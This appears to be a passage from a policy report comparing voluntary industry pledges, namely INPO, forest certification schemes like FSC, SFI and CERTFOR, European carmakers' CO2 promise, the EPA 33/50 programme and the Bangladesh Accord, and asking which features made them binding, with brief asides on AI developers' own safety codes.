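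The pressures that brought utilities into INPO are weaker for these startups. They compete for investors and customers and have new designs to protect, so they have more reason to keep rival engineers out. Reactors below 100 megawatts are outside the Price-Anderson pool, so their owners and the utilities would not have to pay for each other's accidents. Insurers may still push the startups to join, since they refer to INPO's practices when deciding whether to cover a reactor and at what price. The startups also share the industry's reputation whether they join or not, so the utilities have good reason to worry about them. Jeff Place, an INPO executive, warned of "the risk to the entire industry" if the newcomers stay outside.

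Meanwhile, the NRC plans to reduce its oversight. Its chair, Ho Nieh, called INPO's process "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does", and he has justified plans for fewer inspections partly by citing the industry's strong safety culture. *A 'wholesale revision' of US nuclear rules is on the table* (Martucci, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the agency also proposed to reduce the reporting of non-emergency events and allow more flexible staffing in control rooms. These changes may be reasonable for plants with decades of good performance, but at Peach Bottom the industry's self-discipline took hold only after the NRC had shut the plant.

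## What happened when the timber industry set up rivals to the Forest Stewardship Council?

Timber companies can choose among several codes, whereas American nuclear utilities had only one inspection body to join. Environmental groups founded the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) in 1993, and industry associations and landowners soon set up rival schemes, which now certify far more forest than FSC does. The main American rival has tightened its rules, but FSC has tightened its own further and in ways that cost companies more. In Chile, where companies used both kinds of scheme in the same years, FSC slowed the clearing of natural forest, while the industry's scheme had no measurable effect.

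### How the Forest Stewardship Council works

Governments failed to agree on a binding forest convention at the 1992 Rio Earth Summit. Many leading environmental groups then turned to certification, hoping it would achieve more, according to Cashore, Auld and colleagues (2007) in *Can non-state governance 'ratchet up' global environmental standards?* Greenpeace and the World Wildlife Fund were among the groups that started the FSC the next year.

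A forest manager who wants the FSC label must follow ten principles, including obeying the law, respecting indigenous peoples' rights and looking after forests of high conservation value. More than two dozen countries have their own detailed versions of these principles. Blackman, Goff and Rivera Planter (2015) explain in *Does Eco-certification Stem Tropical Deforestation?* that FSC leaves the inspections to independent certifying bodies. These bodies' auditors list the changes a manager must make to gain or keep a certificate. The manager chooses and pays the auditor, which creates the usual conflict of interest.

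Sawmills, paper makers and other companies that handle the wood need a separate chain-of-custody certificate to pass on the label. FSC (2026) counted 68,037 of these certificates, along with 171.4 million hectares of certified forest, an increase of 7.4%.

FSC's members vote in environmental, social and economic chambers. Each chamber has a third of the votes, split equally between members from the global North and South. Organisations hold 90% of the vote in each half and individuals hold the rest, according to FSC US. Organisations in the northern half of the economic chamber therefore control about 15% of the total. Each chamber also elects four of the 12 directors, according to FSC UK's *Global Governance & Staff*.

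A motion needs the agreement of all three chambers, so industry can't write the rules alone but can stop others from changing them. In *Key changes blocked by industry at "make or break" FSC meeting*, the campaign group Earthsight accuses timber companies of organising to veto the most important reforms.

### The rival schemes

The American Forest & Paper Association, a trade body, created the Sustainable Forestry Initiative (SFI) in 1994. *Competing Environmental Labels* (Fischer and Lyon, 2014) describes it as an alternative that gave companies more flexibility than FSC. In Europe, forest owners' groups launched what is now the Programme for the Endorsement of Forest Certification (PEFC) in 1999. PEFC endorses national schemes and counts the forests they certify towards its total.

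PEFC-certified forests covered about 296 million hectares in September 2025, according to PEFC's *Publications*. That was 1.2 million hectares less than a year earlier but still more than 7% of the world's forests, according to Wood Central's *More Than 7 Per Cent of the World's Forests Are Now PEFC-Certified* (2026). SFI (2024) put its own area at 150 million hectares. Adding that to PEFC's total would count the same forests twice, because SFI is PEFC's member for the United States and Canada (PEFC, *Statistics, facts & figures*, 2025).

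SFI began as a trade association's programme for its own members, and environmental groups called it a sham. In May 2005 several of them took out a full-page advertisement in the *New York Times* comparing it to "the fox guarding the henhouse". By then SFI was relying much more on certification. SFI reported that its certified area grew from 700,000 acres at the end of 1998 to 154 million at the end of 2008. By 2008 it also had a separate company, SFI Inc., with its own board and an external review panel.

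Today SFI has an 18-seat board on which environmental, social and economic members have equal voting power, much like FSC's chambers. How much this balances the industry's influence depends on who fills the seats. The environmental members listed by SFI include the heads of Nature Conservancy Canada and the Arbor Day Foundation, but also the head of the Society of American Foresters, a professional body. One of the social members works for the North Carolina Forestry Association. SFI's board approves its standards, whereas at FSC an assembly of all the members, including campaign groups, has the final say.

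PEFC includes national schemes and 33 international stakeholder members. Most of the stakeholders that PEFC (2026) names are timber and paper companies or trade associations, but one is an international federation of building and wood workers' unions.

### How campaigners and a retailer changed the choice in Chile

An industry faced with a campaigners' standard can help write it or develop a competing one. *Impacts of nonstate, market-driven governance on Chilean forests* (Heilmayr and Lambin, 2016) takes this point from *Governing Through Markets* (Cashore, Auld and Newsom, 2004) and describes how companies in Chile did both.

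American retailers were asking Chilean suppliers for more sustainable timber. Chile's main forestry trade association worked with several quasi-governmental agencies to develop a national certification scheme, CERTFOR, which PEFC later endorsed. The country's two largest forestry companies, Arauco and CMPC, certified most of their subsidiaries under CERTFOR. Some other companies sought FSC certification.

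Environmental groups considered CERTFOR too weak and appealed to customers. In September 2002 ForestEthics advertised in the *New York Times*, urging Americans to buy Chilean timber only if FSC had certified it. As the pressure grew, Home Depot, the American hardware chain, helped bring Arauco and CMPC together with their critics. In 2003 the two companies promised Home Depot and ten environmental groups that they would stop clearing natural forest on their land. A third company, MASISA, made a similar agreement in 2007, which brought the share of Chile's plantations under the moratorium to 64%.

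The groups kept criticising CERTFOR, and Arauco and CMPC eventually sought FSC certification as well. Both companies are now also stakeholder members of PEFC, a rival to the FSC.

### Did competition raise or lower standards?

Fischer and Lyon built a mathematical model of this kind of contest. Each company in the model can reduce its environmental damage by an amount *s*, at a cost of *θ* per unit, and *θ* varies from company to company. Buyers will pay a price *p(s)* that rises with *s*, though by less and less. They can't see *s* for themselves, so without a label no company bothers to improve. If a label requires a level *s*, a company joins when the higher price more than covers the cost:

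*p(s) − θs > p(0)*, which means *θ < [p(s) − p(0)] / s*

A stricter label attracts fewer companies. The environmental group chooses the level of strictness, *s*, that produces the most total improvement (*s* multiplied by the share of companies that join). The industry chooses the level that produces the most profit, which is lower under fairly general assumptions.

In one worked example, Fischer and Lyon use the price function *p(s) = ln(1 + s)* and spread companies' costs evenly between 0.1 and 1.1. Multiplying each standard by its share of companies gives the total improvement in the last column.

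| Labels on the market | Environmental group's standard (share of companies) | Industry's standard (share of companies) | Total improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental group's only | 9.0 (15.6%) | none | 1.40 |
| Industry's only | none | 2.16 (43.2%) | 0.94 |
| Both | 9.0 (8.4%) | 1.53 (42.3%) | 1.40 |

When the industry introduces its own label alongside the stricter one, about 7% of all companies switch to it, and their improvement drops from 9 units to 1.53. Another 35%, which had done nothing, now improve by 1.53 units, which exactly offsets the loss. The industry also sets a looser standard than it would if its label were the only one, because the strict label has already attracted the companies that can improve most cheaply, and the others would rather do less.

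The exact balance depends on costs being evenly spread. Fischer and Lyon ran simulations with other spreads and found that a second label tended to help when only a few companies could improve cheaply, because one strict label would have left out most of the industry. It tended to do harm when most companies could, because one strict label could have covered them. In a simulation where buyers already paid well for small improvements, the environmental group's share of companies fell from 80% to 20%, even though it loosened its standard to compete. Industry profits rose in every case, so companies have a reason to launch a rival label whether or not it does any good.

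The model assumes that buyers know exactly what each label means, which is doubtful, and that environmental groups don't campaign against the industry's label, which is plainly wrong for timber.

Campaigning may be why SFI's rules became tighter over time. Judge-Lord, McDermott and Cashore (2020), in *Do Private Regulations 'Ratchet Up?'*, compared the American programmes of FSC and SFI. They distinguished between the range of subjects the rules cover, how closely the rules prescribe what a company must do, and the level of performance they demand. Both programmes became more prescriptive, FSC more so than SFI. FSC's additions were also more likely to cost companies money, while many of SFI's may have benefited companies.

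These findings do not refute the model. Fischer and Lyon compare an industry label that has a strict rival with one that has none, and nobody can observe what SFI would have required without FSC. The trade association created SFI as an alternative to FSC, so without FSC it might not have written a forest code at all.

### One rule compared

Clear-cutting means felling nearly all the trees in an area at once. SFI (2022) limits the average clear-cut to 120 acres, except where a company needs to exceed that to obey the law, meet an ecological objective or respond to a natural disaster. Because the limit applies to the average, a company that makes three clear-cuts of 60 acres can make a fourth of 300. SFI lists this rule under visual quality rather than water or wildlife. Under the same heading, it requires new trees to be at least three years old or five feet tall before the company clear-cuts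 adjacent land, though companies may use other methods to the same end.

For streams, SFI requires companies to meet or exceed their state's best management practices and to have a programme for protecting water. It does not set its own width for the strip of trees to leave along the bank, so a stream's protection may depend on which state it is in.

FSC US's *FSC-US Forest Management Standard* (2018) has one appendix of regional limits on the size of forest openings and another of regional requirements for streamside zones. The new American standard, which took effect in April, keeps some regional requirements, and certificate holders have 18 months to adopt it (FSC 2026). An auditor can measure a clearing against a fixed limit, whereas confirming that a company has a programme for protecting water is closer to what Responsible Care's auditors did.

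The schemes have also faced disputes over conversion, the replacement of natural forest with plantations or other land uses. When SFI drafted its 2022 standard, some members of the public asked it to protect all natural forests from becoming plantations and to ban conversion to non-forest uses. SFI replied that the draft and its guidance already addressed this. A company could therefore sell wood under a "sustainable forestry" label while following a conversion rule that critics considered far too weak.

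FSC relaxed its own rules at its assembly in Bali in October 2022, when it reversed its policy on pulp and paper companies that convert forest to plantations. Earthsight calls that policy one of FSC's "most sacred rules". Competition from PEFC could have contributed, if FSC loosened its standard to win companies back. Earthsight instead blames the timber industry's power inside FSC.

### Did certification protect forests?

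Heilmayr and Lambin used government property records and land-use maps to measure how fast Chilean forestry companies turned natural forest into pine and eucalyptus plantations. Between 1986 and 2011, the companies converted 38% of the natural forest on the land studied. The researchers combined matching with difference-in-differences to compare how conversion rates changed between 1986–2001 and 2001–2011. The margins in the table are 95% confidence intervals.

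| Scheme covering the property | Estimated effect on yearly conversion rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| FSC only | −0.87 (± 0.37) |
| Moratorium only | −0.51 (± 0.30) |
| CERTFOR only | No significant effect |
| Any of the three, alone or combined | −0.34 (± 0.29) |

The FSC effect is substantial, given that the average conversion rate in the first period was 2.35% a year, and it remained significant under all three of the study's statistical models. The combined result lost significance when Heilmayr and Lambin allowed for similarities between properties owned by the same company. Properties under several schemes generally did no better than those under one.

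All three schemes prohibited converting natural forest in future and called for monitoring by outsiders, so the written bans on conversion don't explain why FSC did better than CERTFOR. But FSC also restricted the certification of plantations that had replaced natural forest since 1994. Unlike the other two schemes, it therefore gave companies that hoped to join one day a reason to stop clearing before they signed anything.

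The companies that chose FSC were also different. Nearly all those it certified in its first five years in Chile had helped write its Chilean standard, and FSC properties tended to have lower conversion rates already. The study's method accounts for lasting differences like these, but not for the possibility that a company privately decided to stop clearing forest and chose FSC for that reason. Heilmayr and Lambin think that cooperation between companies and environmental groups produced better results, but they acknowledge that three schemes are too few to prove it.

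Even the successful schemes saved little forest compared with what Chile lost. Heilmayr and Lambin estimate that the three schemes together conserved 3,820 hectares, about 3% of the 124,000 that companies converted over the 25 years. Overall, conversion on participating properties fell by 2% to 23%, although the companies had promised to end it. The estimate probably understates how well the companies kept their promise, because the second period includes several years before the schemes took effect.

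Blackman and colleagues found no detectable effect of FSC certification on deforestation in Mexico, first in 2015 and again in the version they published in 2018. The 2018 version used the same combination of methods as the Chilean study. Mexico had only 48 certified forests when they wrote the first version, so a modest benefit would have been hard to detect.

The certified Mexican forests may also have had less room for improvement. In Chile, properties in the three schemes had been losing natural forest at 1.83% a year, more than double the rate across central Chile. Mexico lost just over 0.5% of its forest a year in the 1990s, and rural communities control most of what remains. In another study, Blackman and colleagues examined more than 1,000 corrections that FSC auditors had demanded from 35 Mexican forest operations. Most of the corrections involved minor procedures, and the auditors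 focused more on social, economic and legal matters than on the condition of the forest.

Results outside Chile are mixed. In their 2015 review, Blackman and colleagues found only six quantitative studies that tried to account for which forests seek certification. One found that FSC reduced deforestation in Indonesian Borneo but left more small gaps in the remaining forest. Two master's theses found no reduction in deforestation in Peru or Cameroon. In Sweden, researchers found that neither FSC nor PEFC certification made landowners more likely to obey the rules on areas of high conservation value. FSC's advantage over an industry scheme in Chile may therefore not hold in countries with different laws and landowners.

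### What follows when a company can choose its code?

When companies can choose among several codes, outsiders learn less about a company's conduct from its certification unless they ask which code it follows. In Fischer and Lyon's worked example, the average certified company improves by 9 units when only the strict label exists, but by only about 2.8 when the industry's label is also available. If buyers paid the same for any "certified" wood, no company would have a commercial reason to meet the stricter standard. ForestEthics avoided this problem in Chile by telling customers to insist on FSC by name.

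Rival schemes also make it riskier for a strict scheme to tighten its rules, because members can leave for a looser one and still have a label to show customers. In every simulation where the environmental group responded to competition by loosening its standard, the environment ended up worse off than with the group's label alone. A company that writes its own code, as AI developers do, can loosen it without switching to a rival scheme.

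A strict scheme can sometimes lead a looser one to raise its standards. Early outside assessments of CERTFOR found weak protection for natural forests, but its final standard for plantations clearly limited the conversion of those forests. Heilmayr and Lambin suggest that FSC's presence may have strengthened the standard. A looser scheme can also bring in companies that would never have accepted the strict one, and in Fischer and Lyon's example such companies make up most of those with a label.

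Fischer and Lyon conclude that governments could sometimes protect the environment better by keeping an industry label off the market, but officials would need to know a lot about companies' costs and what buyers will pay. Officials may prefer to leave the work to certification schemes. In *How to Design Effective Non-State Certification Systems to Harness Markets*, Cashore notes that even those who would rather regulate may end up promoting certification.

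## Do pledges depend on the threat of regulation?

Timber companies sought certificates largely because customers and campaigners wanted them. Carmakers and chemical companies have more often made pledges to prevent legislation. Such pledges seem to weaken when the threat of legislation fades. The threat may also be more effective at getting companies to sign than at making them follow through.

### How a pledge can head off a law

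Maxwell and colleagues compare campaigning for a law to entering a market. Campaigning takes time and money, so the public will do it only if the law would bring enough in return. A company can therefore deter a campaign by giving people part of what they want.

Suppose a law would be worth 50 to the people living near a plant, and campaigning for it would cost them 30, so a successful campaign would leave them 20 better off. If the owner voluntarily makes improvements worth 25, a law would add only another 25, which is less than the campaign would cost. The residents therefore don't campaign, and they end up 25 better off instead of 20. The owner has made only half the improvements the law would have required.

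Suppose a law would cost a company 100 and has a 40% chance of passing, so its expected cost is 40. A pledge costing 20 would cut that chance to 10% and the expected cost to 10. The pledge saves 30, so it is worth keeping. Then an election brings in a government less interested in regulation, and the chance of a law without the pledge falls to 15%. If the pledge still cuts the chance to 10%, it now saves only 5 and costs 20, so a company that cares only about money will drop it.

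In general, a pledge pays for itself if

*cost of the pledge < cost of the law × (chance of the law without the pledge − chance with it)*

With these numbers, the threat has to stay above 30%. The pledge must also reduce the threat. If the law has a 95% chance of passing without the pledge and 90% with it, the pledge again saves only 5.

Companies that make a joint pledge also have a reason to free ride, even when the pledge benefits them all. Suppose ten companies would each pay 100 if a law passed. Together they spend 200 on the pledge, or 20 each, and reduce their combined expected costs by 300. If each company's efforts lower the chance of the law by only three percentage points, a company that quietly stops saves 20 and adds just 3 to its own expected cost.

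All this assumes that a pledge makes people less keen on a law. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* supports that assumption with experiments on voters, activists and government officials. Fairly modest voluntary programmes dissuaded all three groups from seeking stricter regulation, and the effect was strongest when every company in an industry took part. The residents in the example above were right to stay at home because the improvements were real. But if people overestimate what a modest programme will achieve, a company can avoid a law without giving them much.

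Evidence that companies respond to the threat of regulation is more indirect. Maxwell and colleagues measured the threat by the growth of conservation groups, but members of those groups can also protest or sue, so companies may have been responding to the risk of protests and lawsuits rather than to the prospect of a law.

### The European carmakers' promise

In 1996 European governments set a goal of cutting the average new car's carbon dioxide emissions from 186 grams per kilometre in 1995 to 120 by 2005, or by 2010 at the latest. The European Parliament wanted binding limits, but the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, negotiated with the European carmakers' association, ACEA. In July 1998 ACEA promised an average of 140 g/km by 2008, about 70% of the cut governments wanted.

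The European Commission's *Implementing the Community Strategy to Reduce CO2 Emissions from Cars* (1998) records the bargain between the Commission and ACEA, the European carmakers' association. ACEA assumed that its promise would be a "complete and sufficient substitute" for new rules on fuel consumption or carbon dioxide. The Commission warned that it would consider binding legislation if the carmakers did not honour the agreement or missed an interim emissions range set for 2003.

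The carmakers missed the 2008 target. Their new cars averaged 152.3 g/km that year, according to the European Commission's *Progress report on implementation of the Community's integrated approach* (2010). They had made a little under three-quarters of the promised cut. The table shows how the pace changed. The 1995 figure of 185 g/km in its first row comes from Just Auto's *Cars won't make 08 CO2 goal*.

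| Years | What European authorities were doing | Average yearly fall in emissions |
|---|---|---|
| 1995–2000 | Negotiating the pledge, with a law as the alternative | 3.2 g/km |
| 2000–2004 | Relying on the pledge | 2.1 g/km |
| 2004–2006 | Relying on the pledge | 0.5 g/km |
| 2006–2008 | Preparing binding limits, announced in February 2007 | 3.7 g/km |
| 2008–2009 | Adopting the limits, in April 2009 | 7.2 g/km |

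The carmakers' progress in cutting emissions almost stopped as the deadline for their pledge approached, and it resumed once a law was on the way. By the end of 2006, they would have needed to cut emissions by almost 10 g/km a year to keep their promise.

This fits the pre-emption argument well, but other things changed too. Transport & Environment's *How Clean are Europe's Cars?* (2009), a report by a campaign group, attributes the fuel-saving models of 2008 to the coming regulation, record oil prices and new car taxes based on emissions. The recession also changed what people bought, especially in 2009, and the early cuts may have been the easiest.

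The argument is harder to apply to the Japanese and Korean carmakers, which had promised to reach 140 g/km by 2009 and faced the same European authorities. Between 2004 and 2006 the Japanese companies cut their average CO2 emissions by 8.3 g/km, while the European companies cut theirs by 1.0. In 2009 the Japanese reached 142.6 and the Koreans 141.8, very close to the target. ACEA's members were still at 145.1, a year after their own deadline. The threat of a law may have affected the pace, but it can't explain why some carmakers did much better than others.

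ACEA's promise also invited free riding because its target was an average across 11 companies. The companies had agreed only to "make every endeavour" to contribute, so none had a target of its own to miss. The Commission was also reluctant to admit publicly that the pledge was failing, which gave carmakers little reason to fear a law. Partway through the agreement, a Commission official told Just Auto anonymously that the carmakers would miss the target, but that it was "politically incorrect to say it". The official expected an average of 145 to 148 g/km, but the actual average was higher.

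### A pledge that could not stop the law

The US government's 33/50 Program provides a different test of the pre-emption argument. Legal limits on the targeted chemicals were already coming, so companies had good reason to cut their releases, but a pledge could do little to prevent the law. If the argument is right, pollution should have fallen, but the pledge itself should have had little effect.

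The EPA (1999) could measure the pledges of 779 companies, and 593 of them met or exceeded their goals. Together, those 593 had promised to cut releases by 316 million pounds and cut them by 492 million. The other 186 cut theirs by 14% between 1988 and 1995, less than the 40% achieved by companies that never joined.

The large overshoot suggests that many companies had promised less than they were going to do anyway. An international treaty was already forcing them to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and these accounted for the largest reductions. But companies also cut the programme's other chemicals by 50%, so the treaty is only part of the explanation.

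Companies that joined the programme cut their releases faster than those that didn't, but they had been doing so before it began. The yearly rates of reduction are calculated from the EPA's totals.

| Companies | Yearly fall, 1988–1990 | Yearly fall, 1990–1995 | Change in pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joined the programme | 10.8% | 14.6% | 3.8 points faster |
| Did not join | 3.6% | 8.5% | 4.9 points faster |

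Both groups cut pollution faster than before, and the companies outside the programme sped up slightly more. The comparison is crude because a few very large polluters can dominate the totals and it covers only two years before the programme. Still, it does not support the idea that signing made companies cut pollution faster.

More careful studies have produced conflicting results. Bi and Khanna (2012), in *Reassessment of the Impact of the EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program*, found a benefit from taking part. Vidovic and Khanna did not, and neither did Gamper-Rabindran (2006), in *Did the EPA's voluntary industrial toxics program reduce emissions?*

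Vidovic and Khanna left out companies that had not joined, because the EPA gave publicity and certificates to whole companies and they wanted to know what a plant would do without such a reward. If joining led a company to clean up all its plants, including those that had made no commitment of their own, their comparison would miss the benefit. Their result is good evidence that a plant's own signature added little, but weaker evidence that the whole programme achieved nothing.

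### Which companies follow through?

A threat of punishment under an existing law works differently from a threat of new legislation. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) studied American industrial plants covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003 to find out which of those that had promised to police themselves did so.

Plants were more likely to keep their pledges when regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and less likely when they had pledged under an explicit threat of sanctions. Plants with poor records of obeying the law followed through least.

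The pre-emption argument can explain the finding about threats, even though the two may seem to conflict. If signing is enough to remove the threat, a company gains nothing further by doing what it promised. Surveillance continues after the company signs, so it still has something to lose by breaking its promise. Threats may also get reluctant companies to sign. Short and Toffel put more weight on motivation, and argue that enforcement can strengthen or undermine a company's own sense that it ought to obey the law. These explanations are hard to separate, and all could be partly right.

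Plants with a long list of violations are the least likely to keep a promise of better conduct, which matters to any regulator hoping to use pledges to reform the worst companies. The same was true of Peach Bottom, where managers answered years of bad reports with new plans until the nuclear regulator shut the plant.

### Do codes buy leniency?

Companies may also join a code hoping to avoid inspections, and some governments openly offer this. Under Mexico's Clean Industry Program, companies that obtain a certificate can in effect delay inspections and possible fines, according to Vidovic and Khanna.

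The EPA officially denied rewarding companies in the 33/50 Program with less scrutiny. But Innes and Sam (2008), in *Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law*, found evidence that companies that joined did receive less scrutiny, and that they joined partly because they expected it. They also found that the programme reduced pollution, so the regulator got something in return. They suggest that an unspoken promise of leniency may be good policy if it leads companies to adopt cheaper ways of cutting pollution.

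Members of Responsible Care seem to have received leniency too. *Does voluntary self-regulation provide regulatory relief?* (2018) compares how often federal workplace safety inspectors visited members and other companies. It mainly measures planned inspections, because they are the only kind that a plant's current performance does not trigger. Members had fewer planned inspections, and inspectors may have been more lenient with them during those visits. But members were no less likely to be inspected overall, since inspectors also visit for other reasons.

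Fewer planned visits would make sense if members were safer, because inspectors could spend the time at more dangerous plants. But the evidence that members were safer is mixed. If they were not, inspectors were rewarding them merely for belonging to the programme.

Leniency can also weaken the code it is meant to encourage. Short and Toffel found that companies were more likely to keep their promises when regulators watched them closely. If regulators respond to a promise by watching less, they remove one of the main reasons to keep it. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger suspected something like this after finding more pollution at Responsible Care plants. The inspection study gives their suspicion some support, although it covers safety inspectors, who don't enforce pollution laws.

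It would be safer for regulators to reward results. Inspectors could visit a company less often after several years of low emissions or few leaks, and return to the normal schedule if the figures got worse.

### Do codes delay laws or prepare them?

The carmakers' agreement is a good example of delay for critics of voluntary codes. The European Parliament had called for binding limits in April 1997. The law that followed set an average of 130 g/km, but it applied to only 65% of new cars in 2012 and did not cover all of them until 2015. About 65% of the new cars registered in 2009 already averaged less than 130 g/km, so the first stage required little change across the industry as a whole. Governments had originally set 2010 as the latest date for reaching 120 g/km, but that year the Commission thought Europe was unlikely to get there even by 2012.

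Europe might not have passed a law in 1998 even without the carmakers' pledge, since its governments had accepted the idea of a voluntary agreement. In that case the pledge did not delay regulation, and cars became somewhat cleaner in the meantime. Nobody can know how the vote would have gone, but the carmakers clearly hoped to avoid a law, and Europe did not pass one for a decade.

The agreement also made the eventual law easier to write. It included a numerical target, a deadline and an agreed way of measuring emissions, and the Commission set up a system to collect data from national governments, independently of the industry. Official figures therefore made it clear when the carmakers fell short. Transport & Environment, a critic of the agreement, says that this failure inspired the binding targets. The new law also gave each manufacturer its own target, so companies could no longer rely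 on one another.

Responsible Care partly fits the more hopeful view that codes can lead to laws, because by 2002 laws had come to require three-quarters of its original activities. A code can show legislators that a practice is affordable and give them wording to borrow, as AI developers' safety policies later did. Companies that already follow the code may welcome a law because it makes rivals that were spending less bear the same costs.

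But the overlap doesn't show that the code led to the laws. Congress was responding to Bhopal as well, and it had required factories to report their toxic releases before Responsible Care began. The chemical companies may have seen which rules were coming and adopted them early. This would still have helped people living near the plants if the companies carried out the practices before the law required them to, but the pollution studies give little sign that they did.

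## Which features made pledges binding?

Two features look close to necessary. Someone outside the company must be able to find out what it is doing, and bad conduct must harm the company in a way it can't avoid. The other features in the table mostly help, although a small membership and a shared reputation can make things worse.

The entries are judgements, and some were close calls. INPO's inspectors, for example, come from outside the plant but not from outside the industry.

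| Feature | Cigarette makers | Responsible Care | INPO | FSC | Industry forest schemes | European carmakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurable promise | No | No | Partly | Mostly | Partly | Yes |
| Inspection by informed outsiders | No | Weak, from 2005 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Official data instead |
| Real penalty | No | No | Yes | Yes, lost customers | Weak | Only the threat of a law |
| Regulatory backstop | No | Partly | Yes | Weak | Weak | Threatened |
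| Shared losses from one member's failure | Yes | Yes | Yes, very large | Some | Some | Some |
| Few and stable members | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Low cost of compliance | No | Lower for accidents than for pollution | Higher output repaid some of it | No | Yes | Unclear |
| Did conduct change? | No | Pollution no, accidents perhaps | Probably | Yes in Chile, not measurably in Mexico | Not measurably in Chile | Perhaps at first |

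A feature isn't necessary if some pledge changed conduct without it. None of the seven features is enough on its own, because each was present in at least one pledge that failed.

### Measurable promises

The European carmakers missed the precise figure they had promised, but companies can also agree to a target that is too easy. In 2001 the British government set climate targets with 48 industry associations, covering about 12,000 sites, and emissions in the first two years were well below the targets. Companies that fell short could buy emissions permits, but permits stayed cheap and companies traded few of them. Resources (2007), summarising a book of case studies, concluded that the agreements had only a modest effect beyond business as usual.

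A numerical target isn't necessary either, since INPO probably changed conduct without a public one. A target mainly helps outsiders tell whether a pledge has been kept. Official figures showed that the carmakers had missed theirs, but the cigarette makers had only promised to support research, and nobody could say exactly when they broke that promise.

Research on environmental law gives another reason to prefer promises about results. Aragón-Correa, Marcus and Vogel (2020), in *The Effects of Mandatory and Voluntary Regulatory Pressures on Firms’ Environmental Strategies*, reviewed the management literature and found that rules setting a result generally brought more progress than rules prescribing a method. Rules that set a result gave companies a reason to exceed the minimum and look for better techniques. Responsible Care listed more than 100 practices but set no results for companies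 to achieve.

### Inspection by informed outsiders

Well-supported successes are hard to find where the company controlled all the information about its own conduct. But outside monitoring was not always enough. Inspection alone failed at Peach Bottom for more than two years, and Chile's CERTFOR called for outside monitoring but had no measurable effect on forests.

The Gujarat experiment comes closest to separating the effect of inspection from the effect of punishment. Honest audits cut pollution only at the dirtiest plants, which risked a heavy penalty.

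Responsible Care may be an exception, because if it prevented accidents in the 1990s, it did so before the association required outside audits. But fatal explosions become public without auditors. Inspectors matter more when a danger can go unseen until it is too late, as with the corroded reactor lid at Davis-Besse.

### Penalties and regulators

Responsible Care had no working penalty in the 1990s either. If it did prevent accidents, companies may have complied because accidents would have cost them money.

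A penalty can only enforce what a company has promised. From 1996 Denmark refunded almost all of its carbon tax to energy-intensive firms that signed an efficiency agreement, and a firm that broke the agreement had to repay the whole refund. Few voluntary programmes have had such a clear sanction. Yet *Resources* reports that analysts found savings of only 2% to 8%, and describes the upper figure as doubtful because that study covered few firms. The agreements required energy audits and investments that would pay for themselves within a set time. Companies would presumably have made some of those investments anyway.

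The penalty for breaking a pledge can come from outside government, as it did in Chile, where American retailers and the campaigners who pressed them supplied it. This works when customers can identify the product and buy from someone else. Households can't refuse the electricity from a badly run reactor, which may be why INPO relied so heavily on insurers and the nuclear regulator. Pledges therefore seem to need a regulator's backing only where nobody else can penalize bad conduct.

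Some regulators are also too weak to deter companies. Aragón-Correa and colleagues cite Baron and Lyon's finding that the median EPA fine for an environmental violation in 2008 was $2,300, a negligible amount for a large chemical company.

### Shared losses and small memberships

The risk of shared losses gave the chemical companies and the nuclear utilities a reason to create codes, but it gave the cigarette makers a reason to collectively keep quiet about cancer. If one company had admitted that cigarettes cause it, all of them would have lost sales and faced lawsuits.

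A shared reputation can encourage either safety or concealment, depending on what the companies fear. Nuclear utilities feared an accident, which the whole country would hear about, so each wanted the others to run their plants safely. Cigarette makers feared the public learning about a harm that took decades to appear and that nobody could trace to a single brand. Companies that share a reputation have reason to conceal a harm when candour would hurt their industry more than the harm itself.

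When only a few companies sign a pledge, they can watch one another more easily, but they can also more easily agree to do nothing. Five large cigarette makers signed the Frank Statement, and 11 companies shared the European carmakers' target. Only a handful of companies train the most capable AI models, and these cases suggest that their small number is little reason to expect them to keep their pledges.

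### Low cost of compliance

Companies kept no pledge in the table when doing so would have closed the business. The cigarette makers, for example, would have had to close to keep their promise not to sell a harmful product. For less demanding pledges, a low cost of compliance is an ambiguous sign, because it may mean that safety saves money or that the code requires very little. FSC's rules cost companies more than the industry schemes' rules did, and FSC had the larger effect in Chile.

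Cost also affects how many companies join, as in Fischer and Lyon's model of forest labels. In *Green Clubs*, a review of voluntary environmental programmes, Potoski and Prakash (2013) point out that some members, especially small ones, fail because they don't know how to do what they promised. Such companies need an engineer's advice more than a fine. INPO supplied both advice and pressure, so we can't tell from its record which of them improved the plants.

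### Features these cases can't separate

INPO has almost every feature in the table. No other case combines expert peer inspection with such large shared losses, so we can't tell how well INPO would have worked if an accident at one plant had mattered less to the rest.

The regulator's contribution is nearly as hard to isolate, because the managers at Peach Bottom left only after both the NRC had shut the plant down and INPO had sent its letter.

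### The Bangladesh Accord and the Alliance

A factory disaster in Bangladesh led to two safety schemes that make a better comparison than tobacco and reactors, because they began in the same industry within months of each other. On 24 April 2013, Rana Plaza, an eight-storey building near Dhaka, collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Auditors applying a voluntary industry standard had recently visited two of the factories inside.

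In May 2013, clothing brands and unions created the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh. *When industrial democracy meets corporate social responsibility* (Donaghey and Reinecke, 2017) describes it as a contract between more than 200 brands, two global union federations and eight Bangladeshi unions. The brands agreed to help pay for the scheme and to keep up their purchases from Bangladesh for two years. If the unions thought a brand had broken the agreement, they could take the brand to arbitration, and courts in its home country could enforce the decision.

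Gap, Walmart and other companies that objected to those legal obligations launched the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety in July. Its 29 members, all but one of them North American, were legally bound only to pay their fees. Unions could advise the Alliance but had no seat on its board.

The schemes were otherwise alike. They adopted a common set of inspection standards, published their reports and accepted each other's inspections of shared factories. A factory that refused to make repairs could lose its orders from every brand in the scheme.

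The Accord was much larger than the Alliance, with more than 1,600 supplier factories according to Covington (2018), the law firm that represented the unions. Donaghey and Reinecke count 1,454 inspections under the Accord and 662 under the Alliance. NYU Stern (2017) estimated that the two schemes together covered only about 63% of the workers in Bangladeshi factories producing for export.

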